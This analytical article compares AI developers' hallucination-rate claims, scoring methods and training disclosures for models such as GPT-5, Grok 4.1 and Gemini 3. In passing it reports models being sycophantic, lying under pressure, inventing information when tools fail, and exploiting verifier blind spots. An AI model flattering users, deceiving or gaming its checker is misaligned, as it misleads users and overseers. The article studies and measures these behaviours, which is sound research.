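OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to free ChatGPT users on October 7, and on October 29 it replaced that version with one that gives shorter, less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower than GPT-5.6 Luna's. OpenAI gave the rates only in a chart.

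This rise is notable because the new version's answers to health questions were about 12% shorter, and shorter answers usually contain fewer errors. If its answers on the factuality tests were also shorter, its claims must have become less reliable. Its length-adjusted HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 overall and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. The update went to free, Go and signed-out users, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept a different main model.

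OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports results for professional work, coding and cost, but no hallucination rate. The closest measure is the main pass rate on a test of legal assignments, where any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But a submission must also meet every other requirement to pass, so the result doesn't show how much of Astra's lead came from making fewer false statements.

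## What did xAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers report?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the claim closest to OpenAI's. In November 2025 it reported that its Grok 4.1 model had about a third of Grok 4 Fast's claim-level error rate, both on real user queries and on biographies. Google also published large gains for its Gemini models, but on short questions and on answers based on supplied documents. Anthropic, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Meta appear to have made no comparable claim about long answers that year.

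### Grok 4.1

xAI released Grok 4.1 on November 17, 2025, in a version that replies immediately and a version that reasons first. The launch post, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), gives hallucination rates only for the version that replies immediately, with web search on. xAI explains that fast models with search are vulnerable to factual errors because they reason less and can make only a limited number of searches. The baseline was the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast, which had come out two months earlier.

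xAI used two sets of prompts: a sample of information-seeking queries from its live product, and 500 biography questions from FActScore. It showed the rates in charts, and VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* gives the values.

| Web search on | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production queries | 12.09% | 4.22% | 65% |
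| FActScore biographies | 9.89% | 2.97% | 70% |

TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* (2025) has the same figures, except that it leaves out the older model's 9.89%.

VentureBeat wrote that Grok 4.1 "scored 2.97% on FActScore", but that figure is an error rate, equivalent to about 97% on the original scale. The converted score still isn't comparable with those Min and colleagues published, because xAI doesn't say whether it checked the biographies against Wikipedia.

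The two decimal places suggest more precision than 500 answers can give. If the error rates of individual biographies typically varied by about 10 percentage points, the average would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The 6.9-point gap between the two models is too large to be due to chance.

### How xAI averages errors

xAI defines its hallucination rate as the "macro-average of percentage of atomic claims with major/minor errors over model responses". In other words, it averages each answer's error rate instead of pooling all the claims, so an answer with 5 claims counts as much as one with 40.

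The choice can change the size of a reduction. Suppose an older and a newer model answer the same two questions, and the newer one makes one fewer error.

| | Short answer, 5 claims | Long answer, 40 claims | xAI's average | All claims pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 wrong (20%) | 4 wrong (10%) | 15% | 11.1% |
| Newer model | 0 wrong (0%) | 4 wrong (10%) | 5% | 8.9% |

The error rate falls by two thirds under xAI's method and by a fifth when pooled. If the newer model had corrected one error in the long answer instead, the pooled rate would still be 8.9%, but xAI's average would have fallen only to 13.75%.

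Averaging by answer is legitimate, and the original FActScore does the same. But biographies are fairly similar in length, whereas answers to users' queries can run from one line to several pages. A model that improved mainly on brief answers could therefore show a large reduction in hallucination rate on production queries without improving much on long answers. xAI published no claim counts, so outsiders cannot calculate the pooled rates.

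Like OpenAI, xAI doesn't say how it counts an answer with no claims, such as one that admits the search found nothing.

xAI's definition covers both major and minor errors. OpenAI published a separate figure for answers with at least one major error on its production prompts, but xAI did not, so it's unclear whether xAI's major errors fell as much as its minor ones.

### What the post and the model card leave out

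In its launch post, xAI doesn't identify the grader, which could have been a person or a model, with or without web access. xAI also didn't publish the grader's instructions, any check of its accuracy, or the number of production queries.

xAI calls those queries a "stratified sample", which means that it divided them into groups, perhaps by topic, and drew some from each. If it drew equally from common and rare groups, the 4.22% applies to a different mix of queries from the one users send. In the post, xAI doesn't name the groups or say how it weighted them.

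xAI also doesn't report answer length, and one of its own examples shows why that matters. Its post includes two answers to a question about the best places to visit in San Francisco. The previous Grok's answer gives seven prices, including the bus fare and the cost of the Alcatraz tour, while Grok 4.1's gives none. Prices go out of date and are easy to get wrong, so the newer answer has fewer chances for error. xAI didn't choose this example to illustrate accuracy, and one pair of answers proves little, but habitually leaving out such details would lower the hallucination rate.

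xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the safety document published on the same day, contains no hallucination rate at all. VentureBeat lists hallucination among the tests xAI ran under its risk management framework, but the card covers refusals, deception, sycophancy and dangerous capabilities. Two of its tests bear on truthfulness, and Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on both.

| Model card result, lower is better | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.1, non-reasoning |
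|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |

MASK uses 1,000 questions to press a model to lie, then compares its replies with the answers it gives without pressure. The sycophancy test adds a user's wrong guess to a question, for example that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen, and measures how often the model goes along with it.

These results are compatible with the fall in hallucinations, because they use Grok 4 as the baseline and measure how a model responds to pressure or suggestion rather than how often its long answers are wrong. But a model that agrees with a user's mistake also makes a false statement, and the production test would catch this only if the sampled queries contained such mistakes. Grok 4.1 may have been more likely than Grok 4 to confirm a user's mistaken belief.

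### Was Grok 4 Fast a demanding baseline?

Two days later xAI released Grok 4.1 Fast, a model for software developers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025) reports that the model cut the hallucination rate "in half" compared with Grok 4 Fast and performed on par with Grok 4 on FActScore. xAI gave no rates and didn't say whether the claim applies to the reasoning version, the non-reasoning version or both.

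This announcement suggests that Grok 4 made fewer errors on biographies than Grok 4 Fast. If Grok 4.1 Fast also halved the error rate on FActScore, its rate would be about 4.9%, and Grok 4's would be about the same. Grok 4.1's rate of 2.97% would then be about 40% lower than Grok 4's, whereas it is 70% lower than Grok 4 Fast's. The 40% estimate is rough because the models may have run in different modes. Still, as with GPT-5, the size of the reduction seems to depend heavily on which older model the developer chose for comparison.

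### Gemini 2.5

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 model family, includes two factuality tests in its main results, SimpleQA and FACTS Grounding. FACTS Grounding is a Google test that gives the model a document and checks whether its answer is grounded in that document.

FACTS Grounding therefore measures faithfulness to the document, so an answer can pass while repeating an error in the document or fail for adding a true fact that the document lacks. Neither test measures what share of the claims in long, open-ended answers are wrong.

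| Accuracy, higher is better | SimpleQA | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.9% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 87.8% |
| o3 | 48.6% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 27.8% | 82.4% |

Knowing facts and keeping to a document are different abilities. o3 answered many more SimpleQA questions correctly than DeepSeek-R1 but was much worse at keeping to a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly better at this than Gemini 2.0 Flash but slightly worse on SimpleQA.

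The SimpleQA column also can't be turned into a hallucination rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to answer 46% of the questions correctly, but Google doesn't report how many of those were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Models can abstain often, and gpt-5-thinking-mini did so on half the questions.

On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap to a perfect score was 39% smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but only 21% smaller than Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lowest of the six Gemini models Google compared, although it is the natural baseline for a new Pro model.

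Google says its latest models power AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had more than 1.5 billion monthly users. To write a summary, the model searches and reads web pages, much as ChatGPT does with browsing on. The report's main results include no error rate for answers written this way, so they don't cover a very common way people read Gemini's factual statements.

### Gemini 3 and the FACTS suite

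Google again relied on short questions for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* describes a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified as "great progress on factual accuracy". Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 54.5%, so the share of questions without a correct answer fell by 39%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions hallucinations in its text only as a general limitation that the model may share with others.

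In December, Google's AI laboratory expanded its testing with Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), which has four parts:

- Parametric asks trivia questions that the model must answer from memory.
- Search asks questions that often require several web searches in a row.
- Multimodal asks questions about images.
- Grounding v2 is an extended version of the earlier test with documents.

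The overall score is the average accuracy on the four tests. Google DeepMind published 3,513 of the examples, and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, keeps the rest private and runs the tests. The Search questions can be hard, but they have short answers. For example, one asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers.

Gemini 3 Pro led the 15 models tested, scoring 68.8%. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on Search and 35% lower on Parametric. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* gives Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 83.8% on Search and 76.4% on Parametric, which implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 64% on each.

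The gains probably didn't extend to all four parts. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 3 Pro gives overall scores of 70.5% for that model and 63.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average gain of 7.1 points across four parts is about 28 points in total. Search and Parametric rose by about 32 points combined, so Multimodal and Grounding together must have fallen by about 4. This inference is tentative, because the page describes its tests as internal and gives Gemini 3 Pro a different overall score from the December announcement. If it is right, Gemini 3 Pro is much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at finding and remembering facts but no better, on balance, at describing images and keeping to documents.

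Other models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade the answers, according to The Decoder. The researchers average several judges' verdicts to reduce bias, which is sensible because a Google model helps grade Google's models.

### Anthropic, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta

Anthropic appears to have published no claim-level hallucination rate for long answers with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or with Claude Opus 4.5 that November. It approached the problem differently in later safety documents. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a chapter on honesty that covers human feedback, factual questions, factual honesty in several languages, and questions with false premises.

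*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic card, explains that the model answers factual questions without web search and a grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or uncertain. The main score is the share correct minus the share incorrect. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure about 12.9% and got the other 27% wrong, for a main score of about 33. If it had guessed on the questions it was unsure about and got one in five right, it would have had more correct answers but a main score of about 25.

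Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, also penalized wrong answers in its November 2025 Omniscience test and ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. For 2025, there is outside evidence that Claude handled uncertainty well on factual questions, but no developer figure for errors in long answers.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, presented its July 2025 model mainly as a tool for multi-step tasks. The summary of Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) emphasizes a more stable training method and a large set of synthetic training tasks. Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta do not appear to have published a claim-level hallucination rate for long answers with their main 2025 releases (Kimi K2, Qwen3 and Llama 4). Chen and colleagues at Meta did measure long-form hallucination, but for a research model. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, claimed a large reduction in hallucination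 in May 2025, but for tasks such as rewriting and summarizing.

Without a figure, outsiders have no stated reduction to check, but its absence is not evidence of how often these models are wrong.

### The claims side by side

The table includes two of OpenAI's GPT-5 results for comparison. Percentages are error rates unless the cell says "correct".

| Developer and model | Date | Test | Browsing | Baseline | Before and after | Grader published? |
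|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | Aug 2025 | FActScore prompts, claims | On | o3 | 5.7% to 1.0% | Yes, model and instructions |
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking | Aug 2025 | Production prompts, claims | On | o3 | 12.7% to 4.5% | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 non-reasoning | Nov 2025 | FActScore prompts, claims averaged by answer | On | Grok 4 Fast non-reasoning | 9.89% to 2.97% | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 non-reasoning | Nov 2025 | Production queries, claims averaged by answer | On | Grok 4 Fast non-reasoning | 12.09% to 4.22% | No |
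| xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Grok 4 Fast | "In half", no rates | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 | SimpleQA, short answers | Off | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9% to 54.0% correct | Yes, public test |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mid-2025 | FACTS Grounding, supplied documents | Not needed | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0% to 87.8% correct | Public test on Kaggle |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | SimpleQA Verified, short answers | Off | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% to 72.1% correct | Yes, public test |
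| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Dec 2025 | FACTS Search, short answers | On | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors 55% lower | Main judge models named |

In the two production rows, the rate fell from 12.7% to 4.5% at OpenAI and from 12.09% to 4.22% at xAI. These similar figures don't show that the models perform equally, because each company sampled its own users' requests and used its own unpublished grader. xAI averaged by answer, while OpenAI didn't explain its averaging. If OpenAI's grader caught 80% of false claims and xAI's caught 60%, with no false alarms, the true final rates would be about 5.6% and 7.0%, and xAI's rate would be the higher one.

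The FActScore rows use the same set of prompts, but the error rates of 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 2.97% for Grok 4.1 may reflect different rules for counting errors. OpenAI's grader counted a claim as false only if it found a contradiction. xAI doesn't say what it counted as an error, and if it included unsupported claims, its rate would be higher than under OpenAI's rule. The models also differ, since gpt-5-thinking reasons before it answers and this version of Grok 4.1 doesn't. Ranking the developers by relative reduction would mostly compare their baselines.

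The term "hallucination rate" has several meanings. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 short questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. OpenAI's SimpleQA definition gives a hallucination rate of 20%, because 20 of the 100 responses are wrong. Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions, which gives 50%.

The FACTS suite avoids these problems by testing every model on the same questions and, in its Search part, giving them all the same search tool. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.8% on Search is therefore comparable with GPT-5's 77.7%. For long answers, OpenAI and xAI published rates only for their own models, so a fair comparison of GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 would require running both on the same prompts with the same grader.

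## What have developers disclosed about training against false claims?

OpenAI and xAI both said they trained their 2025 models to make fewer false statements, but neither described a factuality reward when reporting the results. The most specific statement about GPT-5 comes from a summary of a launch-day interview, in which an OpenAI researcher reportedly credited a reward that penalizes false assertions. Researchers outside these companies have published complete methods for training against false claims, including formulas and code, and their work shows which details OpenAI and xAI have not disclosed for GPT-5 and Grok 4.1.

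### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-5

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says that one focus of training was reducing factual hallucinations, both with browsing and without, and that it concentrated on complex, open-ended questions about facts. In the launch post, it adds only that it "particularly invested" in reliability on such questions. These are goals, and the card's section on hallucinations doesn't name any reward, claim verifier or training prompts used to reach them.

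OpenAI was more forthcoming about two related problems in the same card. To reduce sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, it scored the models' answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. To reduce deception, it gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI built these tasks in three settings:

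- coding jobs with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access
- questions that required a tool, such as web browsing, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
- requests with something essential missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there

The browsing tasks are directly relevant to false claims because OpenAI says earlier models would invent information when a tool failed. Training on these tasks may therefore explain some of GPT-5's improvement with browsing on. It can't explain much of the improvement with browsing off, because the model had no search tool that could fail.

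The contrast between these sections has two plausible explanations. OpenAI may not have used a separate factuality reward, in which case the improvement may have come from browsing practice, better data or a general reward that happened to favour accuracy. Or it may have used one and kept the details private because a reliable way to reduce hallucinations is commercially valuable. The card doesn't show which is correct.

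### The launch-day interview

Max Schwarzer, who led much of the research for GPT-5, discussed hallucination on the technology talk show TBPN on August 7, 2025. According to TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), he described it as a problem with the reward function and said that a model reliably penalized for asserting false information stops doing it. He also said that an early version of GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's internal standard, and that the team then spent several months rebuilding its post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text.

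The digest is a third party's summary, not a transcript, so its wording may not be his. TBPN's own notes on the episode confirm that he talked about refining post-training to reduce hallucinations, but they don't mention a penalty for false statements.

If the summary is accurate, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with some form of factuality reward. The summary leaves open who or what judged statements to be false, whether that judge could search the web, and whether the penalty applied to long answers, short ones or both. The penalty can't have worked as completely as the summary implies, since gpt-5-thinking still got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong.

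OpenAI later tried a different way of rewarding honesty. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a newsletter article, describes how Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make a version of GPT-5 Thinking confess, on request, when it had broken its instructions or policies. The experiment used a finished model and concerned rule-breaking, so it provides little information about how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to get facts right.

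### Why tests reward guessing

OpenAI's September 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate* and the research paper of the same title trace false statements to two stages of a model's development.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. In the post, OpenAI points out that this text isn't labeled as true or false. Spelling follows patterns, so a large enough model stops making spelling mistakes. But a model can't work out a pet's birthday from patterns, so if the date appears rarely or never in the text, a model that always gives one will usually be wrong.

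Later training should teach the model to abstain in such cases. OpenAI argues that this often fails because most tests score answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The paper includes a proof that abstaining is never the best choice under such a test. Some answer must be right, so at least one possible answer has a chance above zero of being right. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday gives a 1-in-365 chance of a point.

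OpenAI's remedy is to penalize confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), so it should answer only if *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% with a 1-point penalty and 75% with a 3-point penalty.

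Applying this to the SimpleQA results changes the ranking of the models.

| Points per 100 questions | No penalty | 1-point penalty | 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 15 | −65 |
| o3 | 54 | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |

With a 3-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini outscores the much more knowledgeable gpt-5-thinking because it abstains far more often. But under either penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini still scores below zero, the score for declining every question.

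For the paper, OpenAI reviewed the tests on several popular leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. The paper also notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on well-known tests such as GPQA, MMLU and AIME. It cites evidence that models used as judges sometimes mark wrong long answers as correct, even in mathematics.

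The argument is convincing for short questions with one right answer, but it needs an extra step to explain long answers. A model can leave uncertain facts out of a long answer, so the result depends on how the reward treats omissions. Rewarding the number of true claims encourages guessing, while rewarding only precision encourages short or vague answers.

The argument is also about scores on public tests, which OpenAI says "do not directly cause hallucinations". They matter because developers build their models to do well on them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it had changed its own training to discourage guessing. It uses GPT-5 only as an example, comparing gpt-5-thinking-mini with o4-mini on SimpleQA. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that some part of its training encouraged it to decline questions. But gpt-5-thinking abstained on only 5%, so whatever produced the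 effect in the small model did much less in the large one.

### xAI and DeepSeek

xAI described a reward for Grok 4.1, but not one for factual accuracy. In its launch post, xAI says it used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. Because no program can check such qualities, it used "frontier agentic reasoning models" as reward models, which means that other AI systems scored Grok's answers.

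In a later section on hallucinations, xAI writes that it focused in post-training on "reducing factual hallucinations for information-seeking prompts". It doesn't connect this work to the reward models, and factual accuracy isn't one of the four qualities they scored. xAI does call the reward models "agentic", which usually describes a model that can use tools, so they may have been able to search the web and check claims. This is an inference from a single word.

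There is some reason to think xAI did more than reward style and helpfulness, because a reward for pleasing answers doesn't automatically reduce false claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a general quality reward on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10, and after training on that score the hallucination rate on long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1. A stronger judge with web access might give different results.

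DeepSeek disclosed even less about R1-0528, the May 2025 update to its reasoning model, which it claimed hallucinated less when rewriting and summarizing. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models*, a newsletter article, quotes DeepSeek's explanation that the model underwent further "algorithmic optimization mechanisms during post-training", which could describe almost any kind of training. The article lists the fine-tuning data and methods as undisclosed. GDN Online reported that DeepSeek initially gave few details about the update, whereas it had released the original R1 in January with an academic paper.

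### A fully published method

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues at Meta, is a useful standard for judging these disclosures. The team released its training code, data and reward formula. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 7,000 questions that Llama 4, a larger model, wrote to resemble both real chatbot requests and LongFact prompts.

For each question, the model in training wrote four answers. A claim verifier based on VeriScore split each answer into claims and checked them against Google results, and a language model compared the answer with one from the original Llama. The reward was:

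reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × *W*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if the judge preferred the new answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights of the second and third terms are set by *λ* and *μ*. An answer in the wrong format scored −1.

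The biography of the invented botanist Ingrid Solvang shows how the terms trade off against each other. The full version has 8 supported claims out of 10, and the stub has 5 out of 5. This example assumes that the judge prefers the full version, but not the stub, to the original model's answer, and that the logarithm is natural.

| Weights | Full biography | Five-claim stub |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.73 | 0.83 |
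| *μ* = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| *λ* = 0.1 and *μ* = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The stub scores much higher than the full biography on precision alone. Adding the judge's preference makes their scores almost equal, and giving detail more weight puts the full biography ahead.

The team trained a separate model with each of several weightings and averaged the results over six tests, including LongFact and biographies.

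| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail, *λ* = 0.01 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge, *μ* = 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, *λ* = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
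| All three, *λ* = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The headline result, 23.1 points fewer errors and 23% more supported claims, comes from the model in the fourth row, whose reward gave no weight to detail. The model rewarded for precision and detail without the judge had the highest precision, but a separate evaluator, GPT-4o, preferred the original Llama's answers almost two times out of three. The team found that this model had inflated both measures with true statements that had little to do with the question. If a developer published only this model's hallucination rate, the figure would be the best in the table, even though the model was one of the least helpful.

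According to the paper's introduction, rewarding factual accuracy alone makes answers much shorter, but in this comparison the precision-only model gave more supported claims than the original. One possible reason is the extra 1 in the first term's denominator, which discourages very short answers. An answer with one true claim can score at most 0.5, while an answer with 50 true claims can reach 0.98.

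In an example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original Llama invented a founder and a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left both out and added the hospital's address. The improvement therefore came partly from leaving out claims, as GPT-5's improvement on biographies probably did.

Verification takes a lot of computing power. The team cut the time to check an answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, but this took 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as it used to train the model.

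### Rewarding only error-free answers

Chen, Asai and colleagues, mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published a simpler reward, along with code. Their verifier compares the whole answer with passages from web pages gathered in advance. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

Such a reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims passes about 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only about 21%. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When they set the penalty too low, the model was rewarded for brief, uninformative answers.

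With a suitable penalty, the long-form hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a model with VeriScore as the reward. Its hallucination rate fell almost as far, to 40.6%, but its score on a test of general helpfulness dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The model trained with the error-free reward scored 53.9 on the same test.

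The same reward led the model to abstain on short questions, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so scores as high as a correct answer. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model declined 55% of the questions. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before, so it hadn't lost any knowledge.

Some of GPT-5's results look similar. On production prompts, gpt-5-thinking made far fewer wrong claims than o3 with little loss of correct ones, and gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained selectively on SimpleQA. A reward for error-free answers could produce this pattern, but so could the Meta team's reward or better training data, so the results alone don't show which method OpenAI used.

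### Does the verifier resemble the grader?

When a developer trains a model against a claim verifier, the model learns to avoid the errors the verifier catches. Errors the verifier misses are not penalized, so they may persist or even become more common. If the evaluation grader misses the same kinds of errors, the reported error rate will fall further than the true one.

Suppose an older model makes 10 errors in 200 claims. The verifier can catch 6, perhaps because web pages clearly contradict them, and always misses the other 4. After training, the new model makes only 1 of the 6 errors the verifier can catch, but still makes the other 4.

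| | Older model | New model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2-fold |
| Rate from a grader with the same blind spots | 3.0% | 0.5% | 6-fold |
| Rate from a different grader that catches 70% of each model's errors | 3.5% | 1.75% | 2-fold |

Both research teams took some care to keep the verifier and the grader apart.

| Model | Checker in training | Grader in evaluation |
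|---|---|---|
| Meta's factual reasoning model | Llama-3.3-70B with Google results | Original VeriScore, with its own specially trained models |
| Error-free-answer model | Qwen3-32B, looking for contradictions in the whole answer | GPT-4.1 models, checking claim by claim |
| GPT-5, LongFact and FActScore | Not disclosed | o3 with web browsing |
| Grok 4.1 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Meta's training and evaluation checkers were only partly separate, because both were based on VeriScore's design and relied on Google results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training against one verification system may fit the model to that system's quirks, and that they did not have people check the results. The training questions also resembled the evaluation questions in style, because they were modeled on LongFact questions that the evaluation did not use.

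The overlap between GPT-5's training and its factuality tests could range from none to almost complete. OpenAI already had o3 and detailed instructions for using it to list and check claims, so o3 was an obvious candidate for verifying claims in training. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used o3 this way, or whether the training prompts resembled those in LongFact and FActScore, which were both public before GPT-5's release. It chose these tests because they matched its training focus on open-ended questions, which makes them a sensible check on whether the training worked but a weaker guide to other kinds of request. The claim-level error rate of gpt-5-thinking was 65% lower than o3's on production prompts, compared with 81% to 85% lower on LongFact and FActScore. Overlap could explain the smaller reduction on production prompts, but so could those prompts being harder.

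Three of the four deception tests in the system card used the same kinds of problem as OpenAI's training tasks, which included broken tools, missing images and coding jobs with obstacles. This resemblance might have affected the results. The fourth test was AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether a model declines questions that are unanswerable or rest on a false premise.

| Failure rate | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
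|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Deceptive answers, missing chart images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Failures to abstain, AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The AbstentionBench row is 100% minus the recall that OpenAI reports. The model improved far less on a kind of unanswerable question that OpenAI doesn't describe training it on. Part of the difference is probably because a false premise is harder to notice than a missing image. The gains on the first three tests are still useful to anyone whose search tool fails in the middle of a task.

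## Did the claims hold up when outsiders tested open-ended answers?

The claims held up in part. A Chinese competitor ran GPT-5 mini on LongFact and FActScore prompts and measured error rates close to those OpenAI had published. It didn't run o3 or o4-mini, so its results support the low rates but don't test the claimed reduction. No outsider appears to have repeated OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3 on long answers, or xAI's comparison of Grok 4.1 with Grok 4 Fast. Outsiders who asked harder questions found much higher error rates, often above 50%, though most also counted errors more strictly than OpenAI did.

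### A competitor's run on the same prompts

The figures come from ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page, which introduced three of the company's own models and lists scores for them and six rivals on LongFact and FActScore prompts. The error rates in the table are 100 minus each score, which assumes that a score is the percentage of claims judged correct.

| Error rate | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
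|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0.5% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 0.3% | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.4% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 7.2% | 7.1% | 28.8% |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 7.6% | 7.8% | 37.6% |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 8.6% | 13.0% | 49.6% |

For GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* chart gives 0.9%, 1.8% and 3.7% in the same order. The biography rates match closely. OpenAI's biography rate with browsing on was only 1.0%, so ByteDance probably ran its test without search.

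This is decent support for OpenAI's absolute figures. ByteDance is a rival with no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, and its own models came out worst on all three sets. The grader is also unlikely to have been careless, since the same process found errors in 29% to 50% of the Seed2.0 models' claims about people. But ByteDance doesn't name the grader, give the number of prompts or say how it treated answers in which a model declined to write a biography.

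The table can't show whether GPT-5 mini improved on o4-mini, the model it replaced, because ByteDance published no figure for o4-mini. ByteDance also didn't test the full-size GPT-5, whose results OpenAI put in its headlines.

GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on biographies is twice that of GPT-5 mini, an older and smaller model. OpenAI published no FActScore result for GPT-5.2 at launch, so this is a rare outside test of a GPT-5 successor on the August prompts. GPT-5.2 answered 36.8% of ByteDance's SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 26% for GPT-5 mini, but its greater knowledge evidently didn't help on the biographies.

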